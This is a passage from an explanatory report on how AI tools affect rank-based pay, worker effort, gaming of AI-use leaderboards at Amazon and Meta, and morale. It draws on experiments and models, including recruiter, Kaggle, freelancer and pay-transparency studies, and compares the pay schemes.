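Evidence on programmers is harder to apply to a ranked team. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which software engineers with a coding assistant finished a set task twice as fast as those without one. They group it with studies of writing, law and consulting in which weaker workers gained most. But a single set task is more like answering a support ticket than running a software project, where much of the work is deciding what to build.

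In a tournament, a wider gap between workers reduces effort unless the weaker worker was the one who pulled ahead. But a worker who falls behind because a colleague is better at directing an AI may be able to learn that skill. The tournament model leaves out this reason to keep trying.

### When the AI does the work

People may also try less hard because the AI is good enough to rely on. This can happen even to someone who works alone, because it doesn't depend on rank.

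Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications and decided whether the candidate's math skills were good enough for an interview. Some had no help, and others had an AI that was about 75%, 85% or 100% accurate. Those with AI knew how accurate it was and could practice with it. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for their own accuracy, so their pay didn't depend on how the others did.

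Recruiters were more accurate on average with help from an AI, but those given a 75% accurate system did better than those given an 85% accurate one. This difference is statistically clear only on a measure that also accounts for how confident the recruiters were. Recruiters with the less accurate system spent more time on each application and were less likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. Most of their advantage came from the more experienced recruiters.

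In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people put in less effort. In a simplified version, a recruiter who studies an application carefully always gets it right, but only bothers if this raises the chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, careful study adds 25 points, so the recruiter does it. With one that is right 85% of the time, it adds only 15, so the recruiter accepts the AI's recommendation. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 85% when the AI improves.

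Both this experiment and *Backfiring AI?* suggest that a weaker AI can be better for an employer, because it keeps the recruiter alert in one case and preserves the star programmer's lead over colleagues in the other. Recruiters with the perfect system were the most accurate of all, so their inattention did no harm. The star's problem would instead get worse as AI improves, because a perfect copy of the star's methods would take away all of the star's technical advantage.

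Attention becomes more important when people mainly supervise an AI, because a supervisor who stops paying attention is no longer doing the job. According to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao later tried an AI agent that dealt with customers directly while a person watched and stepped in when necessary.

### Why good work can cost more to encourage

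AI can also weaken incentives by making adequate work much easier and excellent work only a little easier. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, analyze this in a model with one employer and one worker, so there is again no ranking. Careful work always succeeds, while adequate work succeeds only some of the time. The employer can't see which the worker has done and can't impose fines for failure. To make careful work worthwhile, it has to pay a bonus for success of at least:

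bonus = (cost of careful work − cost of adequate work) ÷ (1 − chance that adequate work succeeds)

Suppose Ana handles a large customer account. Success is worth $1,000 to the company, and adequate work succeeds half the time. She has no better job to go to, so she will accept any pay that makes up for her effort.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Ana of careful work | $400 | $350 |
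| Cost to Ana of adequate work | $150 | $50 |
| Bonus needed for careful work | $500 | $600 |
| Company's profit from careful work | $500 | $400 |
| Company's profit from adequate work | $350 | $450 |

The AI makes both kinds of work easier, but the difference in effort between them grows from $250 to $300, so the company would have to pay more for careful work. It earns more by settling for adequate work and paying Ana just enough to cover her effort. Its profit still falls from $500 to $450, and Ana's gain from the job, after the cost of her effort, falls from $100 to zero. Fahn and colleagues call this a shift from a good job to a bad one. The company might prefer that the tool didn't exist, but Ana has a reason to use it. While the bonus is still $500, she gains $200 on average by doing adequate work with AI, compared with $100 by doing careful work without it.

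A tournament would have the same problem. If careful work raised Ana's chance of winning by as much as before, the prize spread would have to grow by a fifth to keep that work worthwhile. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) uses a more general model, in which workers differ in skill and choose their own effort, and also finds that AI assistance can lower productivity.

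These are models, and people with AI don't necessarily work less. Emory Business describes research by Wei Jiang and colleagues in which people who moved into jobs with high exposure to AI worked 3.5 more hours a week. Longer hours don't measure how carefully people do each task, but they make it less likely that people are making less effort.

If a star's results get worse after an AI tool arrives, the pattern of the decline can help an employer find the cause. A star who has lost the reward for being ahead is likely to put less effort into everything that counts towards the ranking, including work done without AI, and to recover if the company switches to a piece rate. A star who relies too much on the tool is likely to do worse mainly on the tasks where it helps, and a piece rate that counts only finished tickets wouldn't fix that.

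## What does a ranking measure when AI does part of the work?

Employers rank people to find and reward the best work. This works only if skilled people usually get better results than unskilled ones. If an AI tool does enough of the work, everyone's results may be equally good, and luck then decides the order. If the employer ranks people by how much they use AI, the person most willing to waste it may come first.

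### When skill stops showing

*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest in which each worker divides effort between creative and routine work. For a software engineer, creative work includes designing a new kind of system or working out what a client with a vague request needs. Skilled people get more done in creative work with the same effort. Routine work, such as writing standard code, follows known rules. Everyone gets the same results from the same effort on it, and better AI makes that effort more productive.

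Each worker's average result is the sum of two parts:

average result = creative output (effort, skill) + routine output (effort, AI strength)

Luck then moves the result up or down. The employer wants creative work but sees only the total, and awards prizes by rank. Good results also bring workers other benefits, such as a better reputation, whatever their rank.

In one of the paper's examples, each unit of creative effort adds points equal to the worker's skill, and each unit of routine effort adds points equal to the AI's strength. A total effort of e reduces the worker's payoff by e²/2. If there are no prizes and each point is worth 1 to the worker, workers do only the more productive kind of work, and their average result is the square of their skill or of the AI's strength, whichever is larger.

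| AI strength | Engineer with skill 1 | Engineer with skill 2 | Engineer with skill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 9 |
| 3.5 | 12.25 | 12.25 | 12.25 |

When the AI is weak, all three engineers do creative work. An extra point takes the most skilled engineer a third of a unit of effort and the least skilled a whole unit, so the most skilled aims higher. A ranking reveals skill only if skilled people need less effort to get good results.

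At a strength of 2.5, the two weaker engineers both do routine work and only luck separates them, though the strongest engineer still stands out. At 3.5, even the strongest achieves more through routine work. An extra point then takes each engineer the same 0.29 units of effort, so they all try equally hard and only luck determines the ranking. Results are also higher than ever, so a manager who looked only at the scores would not notice the problem.

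In the general model, each kind of work becomes less productive the more of it a person does, so many people do both. The AI's strength still has two thresholds. Below the lower one, even the least skilled worker does some creative work, and more skilled workers get better results on average. Above the upper one, nobody does any creative work, and the ranking provides no information about skill. Between the two, the least skilled workers can't be told apart by their results, but the most skilled still tend to rank higher.

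The thresholds depend on the task and the people. Creative work is more valuable when engineers are asked to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, so only a stronger AI would hide differences in their skill. Qiu and colleagues add that the upper threshold rises if AI teaches people new skills and falls if they lose skills by relying on it. In customer support, where AI has narrowed the gap between strong and weak agents, results are already a weaker measure of skill than they were.

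Qiu and colleagues assume in their model that AI makes only routine work more productive. They cite studies from 2023 as evidence that AI depends on human direction, and they accept that the boundary between routine and creative work moves as the technology improves. Work that counted as creative in 2023 may be routine now, which would leave employers with fewer tasks they can use to distinguish between workers.

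### Who pads their results?

Competition makes people work harder, but not always at what the employer wants. Suppose the AI's strength is 2.5, and the hope of a prize makes each point worth 40% more to the engineers. The two weaker engineers raise their routine effort from 2.5 to 3.5 and still do no creative work. The strongest engineer raises creative effort from 3 to 4.2.

Qiu and colleagues use the term "performance manipulation" for the weaker engineers' response, in which competition leads a worker to do more routine work without doing more creative work. Their general result is that only low-skilled workers respond this way. Workers with intermediate skill do more of both. The most skilled, who would do only creative work without competition, also do more creative work, but they may have to add some routine work to keep their rank.

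Who manipulates depends on how quickly each kind of work becomes less productive as workers do more of it. In another of the paper's examples, the first bit of creative effort is so valuable that everyone does some creative work and nobody manipulates. In a third, creative work soon stops adding much, so workers of middling skill manipulate too. An employer therefore can't assume that only its weakest staff are padding their results.

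### The argument for larger rewards at the top

In the model, larger rewards reduce padding because each extra hour of routine work adds less than the one before. Suppose a weak engineer's first hour of routine work adds 10 points, the second 8, the third 6, the fourth 4 and the fifth 2, while an hour of creative work always adds 5. If the prize is worth three hours of effort, the engineer spends all three on routine work. If it is worth five, the engineer spends the last two on creative work, because a fourth hour of routine work would add only 4 points.

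Qiu and colleagues therefore argue that employers should reward top performers more heavily as AI improves, even though the job as a whole gets easier. Their result applies when each step up the ranking adds at least as much money as it did under the old prizes. With four workers, for example, changing the prizes from 6, 5, 4 and 3 to 6, 4, 3 and 0 produces at least as much effort and reduces the total paid from 18 to 13.

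The result doesn't cover an employer that moves money from second prize to first, because that reduces the gain from finishing second rather than third. Qiu and colleagues also don't say how large the prizes should be once the employer counts their cost. The workers they study can't sabotage each other. In Lazear's model, larger gaps between prizes encourage sabotage, so an employer that widened the gaps to discourage padding might get more sabotage.

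### The evidence from Kaggle

Qiu and colleagues tested their model on Kaggle, a platform where people compete to build the most accurate prediction model. They studied 28 contests held between 2010 and 2021 and collected nearly 1,500 code scripts that contestants had chosen to share. As a stand-in for skill, they used Kaggle's "expert" label, which depends on how popular a person's shared code is.

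A language model divided each script into techniques and classified each technique as creative or routine. It counted a technique as routine if any data scientist would write the same code as a default first step, without knowing anything about the contest. For example, taking the logarithm of a variable was routine, while extracting titles such as "Doctor" from passengers' names, as a clue to their age and social status, was creative.

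| | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Creative techniques per script | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Routine techniques per script | 16.0 | 12.9 |

Some of these gaps arose because experts and others entered different contests. Within the same contest, experts used about 0.4 more creative techniques than others, or roughly 50% more. They did not use more routine techniques, and a large difference is unlikely because the margin of error is about a tenth of the average. Experts also scored 3.6 points higher on a scale where random guessing scores 50 and perfect performance scores 100.

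Each extra creative technique was associated with a gain of 0.9 points for ordinary contestants and 1.3 for experts, while each extra routine technique was associated with a gain of less than 0.1. This fits the assumption that skilled people get more from creative work, although the difference between the two groups is only borderline significant. These are also correlations, and people with more time or better computers might both try more ideas and score higher.

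If other users like inventive code, writing it can earn someone the expert label, so experts would appear more creative even if the label measured nothing else. Fewer than 3% of entries came with shared code, and the contestants who shared it may not be typical.

All the contests took place before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so they only test what happens when AI is weak. The results fit the prediction that rankings then reveal skill, but they don't show whether rankings stop revealing skill when AI is strong. They also don't show that competition causes padding, because the study couldn't observe how the same people would have worked without a contest.

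### Amazon's token leaderboard

Some companies have ranked employees by how much AI they use, often by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Using more tokens costs the company more but may not produce anything useful.

According to The Decoder, Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began recording their token use on internal leaderboards. Employees responded by "tokenmaxxing", or using AI to raise their token counts. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that employees ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the rankings.

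Amazon told employees that the leaderboard counts would not affect performance reviews, but several doubted this, and one told the Financial Times that "managers are looking at it". The leaderboard was therefore not a confirmed case of relative performance pay, but it shows that people may game a ranking when they only suspect that it matters, or because they enjoy winning.

*Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) describes a ranking called Kirorank, which scored staff on their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for developers. Some employees gave AI agents unnecessary work, using computing capacity that Amazon had to pay for. Amazon closed the ranking and said it had been a test version and never an approved tool. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

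Accounts differ on the timing. Tilo places these events in June, while Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) reports that Amazon both set its target and scrapped the leaderboard in May. The Decoder reports that tracking began earlier in the year, which fits better because Amazon employees were already gaming the counts by May 12, when Roytburg's article appeared.

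Amazon then adopted a measure called "normalised deployments". Tilo says it tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, while the Miami Herald says it counts AI-assisted code that the company puts into use. Either would be harder to inflate than a token count. But a minor program update is still routine work in Qiu and colleagues' terms, so a ranking based on this measure could reward many small changes over one difficult one.

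A token ranking is the extreme case of their model, because it gives creative work no weight. It also lacks the usual limit on effort. Ana stops resolving extra tickets when the work becomes too tiring, but an engineer can leave an AI agent running overnight with almost no effort.

Suppose ten engineers compete for a $2,000 bonus that goes to whoever uses the most tokens, and a pointless overnight AI run costs the company $50. If all ten do one run a night for 20 nights, the company spends $10,000 on these runs and the ranking is the same as if nobody had done any. Anyone who added a second run would move ahead, so the engineers would have no reason to stop there.

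### Why companies still count AI use

The argument for such rankings is that people rarely change how they work without an incentive. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without one, although he thought Amazon's approach was unhealthy. If a tool is useful but unfamiliar, rewarding people for using it could help them get past the first difficult weeks.

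Amazon has not abandoned measures such as token use and the number of code changes. In an October memo to the company's software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) called such measures "deeply flawed" and warned against turning them into targets, but also reported that they correlate well with the results that matter. According to Tilo, the memo advised managers to find out why some teams use AI least and to check whether the teams that use it most are delivering more. It didn't specify whether the measures count in formal reviews or promotions.

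Even if the correlation is real, it may be a poor basis for rewards. Amazon's best teams may have adopted AI first, in which case using more tokens would not improve a weaker team. And once careers depend on a token count, people have a reason to raise it without improving their work, which weakens the correlation. Roytburg cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. People have less reason to inflate the counts if managers use them to decide which teams to talk to than if managers use them to rank individuals.

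An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers by token use. Roytburg reports that it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. It came down after the technology publication The Information wrote about it, within days according to Tom's Hardware. There is no evidence that anyone's pay depended on it.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, still defended heavy AI use, saying that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens and had become five to ten times as productive. One exceptional engineer's results don't show what would happen if an average colleague spent as much. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has suggested a fixed standard instead of a ranking. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year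 didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens.

Huang's company profits when people use more AI, and Roytburg notes that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, where similar behavior has been reported, are heavily invested in AI. A fixed standard doesn't prevent padding either. The medical-device company had a monthly quota and still got repeated and off-task queries.

### Hiding reliance on AI

Workers who think that using AI makes them look bad may use it too little. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers in the United States through Upwork, an online labor market, to identify objects in 50 blurred images. For each image, they chose one of 16 categories and then saw an AI's recommendation. If it differed from their answer, they could switch. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

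The freelancers earned $10 and competed for a second job that paid twice as much and would go to 30% of them. A human resources specialist scored everyone, and those who scored higher than others in their group were more likely to get an offer. The specialist saw how accurate each freelancer was and, for two thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate each person would be at the same task with the same AI.

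| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switches when the AI disagreed with the worker | 64% | 56% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55% | 56% (could be chance) |
| Correct at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who were more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

People followed the AI less when the specialist could see whether they did, and they made more mistakes as a result. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also didn't get better at spotting the AI's errors. When Almog simulated the hidden group rejecting the same share of good and bad recommendations at random, its accuracy gains fell to almost exactly those of the visible group.

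Half of the visible group also learned that the specialist had been told about their strong record on Upwork. This made no difference, though some said it raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

To find out what people feared, Almog let them choose which strength their public feedback would emphasize. Confidence in their own judgment was the choice of 12% of those whose AI use would stay hidden and 26% of those who expected the feedback to reveal it. However, the second group had read a reminder in the instructions that heavy AI use might worry future employers, which could have led some of them to that choice.

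### When rewards for AI use distort decisions

The freelancers had good reason to expect a penalty for relying on the AI. Almog later asked 93 of them to score other workers, and paid them partly according to how accurate their partner was in a second job. On a 100-point scale, each additional percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by 1 point, while each additional percentage point of reliance on the AI lowered it by 0.36. Accepting three more recommendations therefore lowered the score slightly more than giving one more wrong answer, even though many of those recommendations would have been correct and workers would have the same AI in the second job.

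Almog also provides a formula for how such a penalty changes decisions. Someone who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever their confidence in their own answer is lower than the AI's accuracy. If the evaluator penalizes AI use, the rule becomes:

switch if own confidence < AI's accuracy − penalty

The penalty, 0.36 here, is how many points of accuracy offset one point of reliance. A worker who expected this penalty would switch to the AI's answer only when less than 49% sure of their own, even though the AI is right 85% of the time.

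The same formula applies when an employer rewards AI use, as Amazon's staff suspected the company did, because a reward is a negative penalty. If the reward is worth 0.10, the worker switches to the AI's answer whenever they are less than 95% sure of their own, and so gives up some answers that are more likely to be right than the AI's. Both the penalty and the reward lower accuracy, and both make the ranking partly a measure of how well people guess what the evaluator thinks of AI.

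This part of the argument comes from a model. The experiment tested only the effect of making AI use visible, and it did so in a short job with strangers. Engineers whose managers praise AI might respond the opposite way.

### Whose result is it?

An employer who wants a ranking to reward people for their own contribution has to separate that contribution from the AI's. Almog could do this fairly well because everyone gave an answer before seeing the AI's. Ordinary work seldom leaves such a record. For example, an engineer who writes a program with AI usually doesn't write a version alone first.

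Even Almog's record doesn't show who deserves the credit. In the group whose AI use was hidden, people were right 55% of the time alone and 79% of the time with the AI, which was right 85% of the time by itself. Using the AI raised their accuracy by 24 percentage points, but they would have scored 6 points higher on average if they had left everything to the AI.

Judging finished work is even harder. Qiu and colleagues had a stronger language model recheck the techniques that a first model had labeled creative, and the two agreed on only 63% of them, even though both could read every line of code. ChatGPT hadn't written any of that code, whereas a manager today might have to judge both whether an idea is creative and whether the engineer or the AI came up with it.

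These studies didn't have managers make that judgment, so they can't show how often managers get it wrong. The Amazon memo provides some indirect evidence. According to the memo, the company sometimes counted tokens and code changes because long-term results take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. Some of the public advice on the problem comes from companies with a commercial interest in it. For example, Human Resources Director relies on experts from Betterworks and Qualtrics, which make software for managing and surveying employees.

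Separating a worker's contribution from the tool's matters most for a ranking when workers use different tools. Suppose Ana scores 86 on a set of tasks with an assistant that would have scored 70 alone, while Ben scores 90 with a newer assistant that would have scored 89 alone. Ben ranks first, although he added 1 point to his tool's result and Ana added 16 to hers. The company could correct for this by running each tool alone on the same tasks and subtracting the tool's score from the worker's. If Ana and Ben used the same tool, the company would subtract the same number from both scores, so their order would not change.

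The correction requires the company to know which tool each person used, and many workers hide their AI use. It also gives Ben no credit for choosing a better assistant, which might be a skill worth rewarding. And it works only for tasks that an AI can attempt without a person.

Another option is to watch people work. Qiu and colleagues report that Google is trying out job interviews in which software engineers repair a broken program with an AI assistant. Interviewers judge how well candidates instruct the AI and check its answers. Watching the work reveals far more than the finished program would, but few managers would have time to do this for everyone in a monthly ranking.

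## What does being ranked against AI do to morale?

"Morale" can mean satisfaction with the job, a belief that pay and rankings are fair, confidence in one's own ability, or the wish to stay. These don't always change together. A worker who drops a place when an AI joins the leaderboard might still like the job but think the ranking is unfair, or might accept the ranking and conclude that they aren't very good at their work. People who raced a robot became less confident in their own ability, although their output fell only slightly. Most of the evidence comes from people who learned how they compared with colleagues, or who worked with AI as an assistant, so it applies to an AI rival only by analogy.

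### Learning that colleagues earn more

In March 2008, the Sacramento Bee newspaper launched a website where anyone could look up the salary of a California public employee. For *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) emailed a random selection of staff and faculty at three University of California campuses about the site, then surveyed all employees a few days later. Among the 6,411 people in the main analysis, the email raised the share who had used the site from 19% to nearly 50%.

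The email lowered an index of satisfaction with job, pay and fairness by about a tenth of a standard deviation among people who earned less than the median in their department. The share of this group who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. People above the median became no happier. The harm was concentrated in the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and a person's pay rank mattered more than the dollar gap. These figures are averages for everyone who received the email, including the many who never looked at the site, so the effect on those who did look may be up to 3.6 times as large.

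If Ana reacts to performance ranks the way these employees reacted to pay ranks, the number of AI rivals could matter a lot. If the company adds four AI agents to the leaderboard and all of them beat her, she falls from fourth of ten to eighth of fourteen, which puts her in the lower half.

But she may not count the AI agents when she compares herself with others. People seem to care most about how they compare with others like themselves. At the one campus where Card and colleagues asked, 87% of those the email had led to the site looked up colleagues in their own department, and only about a quarter looked up well-known employees. The researchers also sent some employees a different email, pointing them to the salaries of top administrators. It had no clear effect on the satisfaction of low-paid staff, though some may not have looked. An AI may seem even less comparable than a university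 president.

The evidence on actual departures is weaker. About two and a half years later, the lowest-paid quarter of those who had received the first email were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have left, a difference that is only borderline significant. By then, news of the website had spread and a severe recession had made other jobs hard to find, both of which would have reduced the difference.

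### When does a gap look unearned?

People may accept being paid less than a colleague if they can see why. In *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018) tested this in a month-long experiment with manufacturing workers in India. In some production units, everyone received the same flat daily wage, while in others each worker's wage depended on their initial productivity relative to the rest of the unit.

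Unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points when workers could not easily observe each other's productivity. It also made coworkers worse at cooperating, even when cooperation was in their own interest. Unequal pay had no detectable effect on output, attendance or cooperation when workers could clearly see that better-paid colleagues produced more. According to a 2015 summary by Breza and colleagues, effort fell more when a worker had been almost as productive as the better-paid colleagues.

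In the factory, workers who could see that a colleague produced more also had good reason to think the colleague deserved more. With AI, a worker can produce more without seeming to deserve more. Suppose Ana and Ben resolved the same number of tickets until the company gave Ben a better AI assistant. Ana can see that he now resolves more, but she may credit the tool. If people only need to see higher output, she should accept his bonus. If they need to believe that the colleague earned it, his bonus could hurt her morale as much as an unexplained pay gap, particularly because the two used to be equals. The factory experiment doesn't show which is right, because the higher-paid workers there had been more productive themselves.

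When the rival is an AI, Ana can easily see its lead, and it receives no bonus for her to resent. She is more likely to object to the rule that lets software compete for a place worth $2,000, especially if the company keeps the money when the AI wins. Showing her more of the AI's results would not answer that objection, because she doesn't doubt that it resolved the tickets.

### Learning one's rank when no money depends on it

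A ranking can affect people even when it doesn't affect their pay. In *First-place loving and last-place loathing*, Gill, Kissová and colleagues (2016) had 306 students work on a repeated task for a flat wage, in sessions of 17. In some sessions, participants learned their rank after each round. When two people had produced the same amount, the computer broke the tie at random, so the researchers could compare people with the same output but different ranks.

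Gill and colleagues found that overall effort was about 20% higher when people learned their rank. Coming first raised effort in the next round by 21% relative to the average among these people, and coming last raised it by 12%. Coming ninth or tenth lowered it by 11%, but even those in the middle worked harder than the average person in sessions without rankings. The researchers suggest that people enjoy winning and dislike being at the bottom.

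If an AI always came first, no person would get the encouragement of first place, unless the best human saw second place as a win. The company could preserve that encouragement by telling people only their rank among humans. In a ranking that included a much stronger AI, someone would still come last among the people, but it is unknown whether that would feel as bad as it does without the AI.

In *Rankings and Social Tournaments*, Barankay (2011) hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to analyze images for a piece rate. Some learned their performance rank, which did not affect their present or future pay. They were 30% less likely to return for more work than those who did not learn their rank, and those who did return were 22% less productive. The productivity figure is less certain because the people who returned may have differed between the two groups. Barankay also describes a companion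 experiment in which furniture salespeople who learned their rank sold over 20% less, even though they earned commission on their own sales.

The results may conflict because the students were in a 90-minute laboratory session, while the online workers could easily go elsewhere. But the salespeople had regular jobs, so ease of leaving can't be the whole explanation. Barankay cites a review of 131 psychology studies in which feedback improved performance on average but reduced it in a third of them. An employer therefore can't assume that a leaderboard, with or without an AI on it, will motivate people.

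### Why top performers resist AI tools

People with a high rank have more to lose when everyone gets the same AI tool. *More to Lose* (SimanTov-Nachlieli, 2024) tested whether this makes them less willing to accept one. In the first three of its five studies, participants guessed people's weights from photographs. They then received randomly assigned, made-up feedback that they were high or average performers compared with others. After learning that a very capable AI might become available to everyone in the following round, they rated how much they supported this.

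The fourth study asked employees to recall a task at which they were either better than their colleagues or about average. The fifth asked them to imagine being a high or average performer in a team of programmers. The table shows average support for the AI on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Setting | Participants | High performers | Average performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing weights, no money at stake | 209 students | 4.92 | 5.39 |
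| Guessing weights, possible bonus for the group's accuracy | 810 US employees | 5.33 | 5.81 |
| Guessing weights, possible bonus for own accuracy or rank | 395 US employees | 5.18 | 5.94 |
| A task from the participant's own job | 619 US employees | 5.15 | 5.39 |
| Imagined programming job, ranks likely to change | 892 US employees, including the next row | 5.48 | 5.82 |
| Imagined programming job, ranks secure | – | 5.91 | 5.62 |

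High performers supported the AI less in every setting except the last, but the differences are small, and more high performers favored it than opposed it. Among the students, 24% of high performers and 11% of average performers voted against having it. One high performer explained, "I don't want the bad ones to be good."

Confidence could also explain the difference, since people who think they are good at a task may see less need for help. The second study separated skill from rank by telling participants both how many guesses they had got right and how they compared with others. Everyone also learned that the AI was right about 90% of the time, more often than any of them were. A high rank reduced willingness to recommend the AI by 0.6 points on a nine-point scale, twice as much as a high score did. This happened even though any bonus would depend on the whole group's accuracy, which the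 AI would have raised.

In the third and fourth studies, high performers were more confident in themselves relative to the AI and more likely to expect it to worsen their standing. Each belief accounted for a roughly similar part of their lower support. But SimanTov-Nachlieli only measured these beliefs, so people who disliked the AI for some other reason may have adjusted their answers to match.

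The fifth study gives stronger evidence because it varied whether the AI threatened participants' ranks. Some participants read that employees at other companies had all benefited equally from the AI, so ranks were not expected to change. Others read that some employees had benefited more and that ranks would probably shift. When ranks were secure, high performers supported the AI more than average performers did. About two-thirds of this reversal came from high performers liking the AI more, and the rest from average performers liking it less, perhaps because it no longer offered them a chance to move up.

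Few employers could honestly make that promise. AI has narrowed performance gaps in customer support, so a top agent there who expects to lose some of their lead may well be right. SimanTov-Nachlieli didn't test whether protecting a top performer's pay or title would work as well as protecting their rank.

Relative pay may add to the resistance, but it isn't the main cause. In the third study, the gap between high and average performers was 0.98 points when the bonus depended on rank and 0.55 when it depended only on a person's own accuracy, but the difference between those two gaps could be due to chance. In the fourth and fifth studies, the pay scheme made no clear difference. An employer that stopped paying by rank would probably still meet some resistance from its high performers.

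All five studies measured opinions about an AI that people had not yet used, with little or no money at stake. The AI was also an assistant, so the high performers feared losing their lead to other people. Nobody asked the high performers how they would feel about ranking below the AI.

### Enjoyment and confidence

People who work with AI often enjoy it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. They spent a day developing ideas for their own business units, such as new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Participants rated their emotions before and after the task.

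Enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose by 0.46 standard deviations more among people working alone with AI than among people working alone without it. The gain was 0.27 for people working with a colleague but no AI, and 0.64 for people working with both. People working alone with AI also became less anxious, frustrated and distressed than those without it.

Part of the enjoyment may have come from the occasion. Participants had signed up to learn about generative AI, so those who worked without it may have found the day less exciting. A single day also can't show whether the enthusiasm lasts once the tool becomes routine.

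The AI improved the quality of people's proposals but not their confidence in them. Participants with AI were 9 percentage points less likely than people working alone without it to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%. They may have credited the AI for the work, or felt less able to judge work it had helped to write. They may also have assumed that everyone else had the same tool, in which case their lower expectations would not reflect how they saw their own ability.

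Nobody in the experiment competed with AI, or knowingly with people who had different tools. To avoid such comparisons, the researchers didn't tell participants that there were several groups. They also chose the best proposals separately within each group to send to business leaders. A company that ranked everyone together would remove both protections.

According to *The New Social Image* (2026), little research has explored how people see themselves and their colleagues in teams that include AI. The paper notes that AI can take over the tasks that make work feel significant and weaken people's sense that the results are their own. If that happens to Ana, she could take less pride in her job even in a month when the AI helped her finish first.

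### Who wants to stay?

Alibaba's support agents were also mostly positive. Five months after its experiment, the company anonymously surveyed agents who had used the AI assistant, and 834 replied. Ni and colleagues report that 61% of those with the highest performance rank and 71% of those in the two lowest ranks agreed that the assistant made them more motivated to work, a gap that could be due to chance. The survey had no comparison group, and people's opinion of a tool is a poor guide to its effects, since top agents' ratings had fallen when they used the assistant.

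Quitting is better evidence of morale than a survey answer, because it means giving up a job. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, among agents with the AI assistant, quitting fell most for those with less than six months' experience. Their quit rate was about 10 percentage points below the usual 25% for such new agents, though managers chose who got the assistant, which may explain part of the difference.

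Customers also wrote in a friendlier tone when agents had the assistant, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. Agents may therefore have stayed because fewer people were rude to them, not because of how they compared themselves with the AI or with one another. Neither this company nor Alibaba's experiment ranked agents against an AI.

The same system could have the opposite effect on new agents if the company ranked them against it. It would no longer give them skills they lacked or spare them some angry customers, as it did when it was their assistant, and it would push those who already ranked low further down the list. The university employees with the lowest pay rank became the most interested in leaving. New agents could react the same way, unless they regard the AI's score as irrelevant to their own.

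## Which pay schemes hold up better?

No common pay scheme does well on all four tests: effort, sabotage, collusion and the risk that workers bear. Paying workers by rank filters out shocks that affect everyone, but it rewards them for holding colleagues back. Piece rates avoid that problem but make pay depend more on luck. Team pay encourages helping but weakens each person's incentive to work.

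### One team, seven schemes

Suppose Ana and nine equally able colleagues have the same costs of effort as in the tournament model. Luck typically moves each agent's monthly count by about 35 tickets, and a common shock moves everyone's count by 40. Under every scheme except team pay, the company sets the rate or bonus so that one more ticket is worth $16 to Ana, which leads her to resolve 32 more than the minimum. It adjusts salaries to keep average pay the same.

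| Scheme | Ana's bonus | Typical swing in her bonus | Her gain from taking one ticket from a colleague | Can everyone gain by slowing down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking of ten people | $1,600 for the top four | $780 | $1.78 | Yes |
| Two rankings of five, by AI access | $1,700 for the top two in each | $840 | $4 | Yes |
| Handicapped AI rival | $1,400 for beating its adjusted count | $710 | None, but $16 from the AI | Only if the handicap follows past results |
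| Piece rate | $16 a ticket | $850 | None | Only if the rate follows past results |
| Fixed standard | $2,100 for meeting it | $1,070 | None | Only if the standard follows past results |
| Piece rate adjusted for difficulty | $16 a ticket, compared with an AI's result on the same work | $400 | None, but $16 from the AI | Only if the rate follows past results |
| Team pay | $1.60 for each ticket anyone resolves | $660 | −$1.60 | No |

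The swing is the standard deviation of the monthly bonus. The handicap row assumes that the common shock affects the AI as much as it affects people and that the AI is otherwise steady. If the shock affects only people, the handicapped AI is no better than a fixed standard, and the swing rises to $1,070.

Ranking filters out shocks that affect all workers, but an all-or-nothing prize adds risk of its own, which offsets part of that benefit. If the company instead paid $16 for each ticket above the colleagues' average, a worker's pay would swing by about $600.

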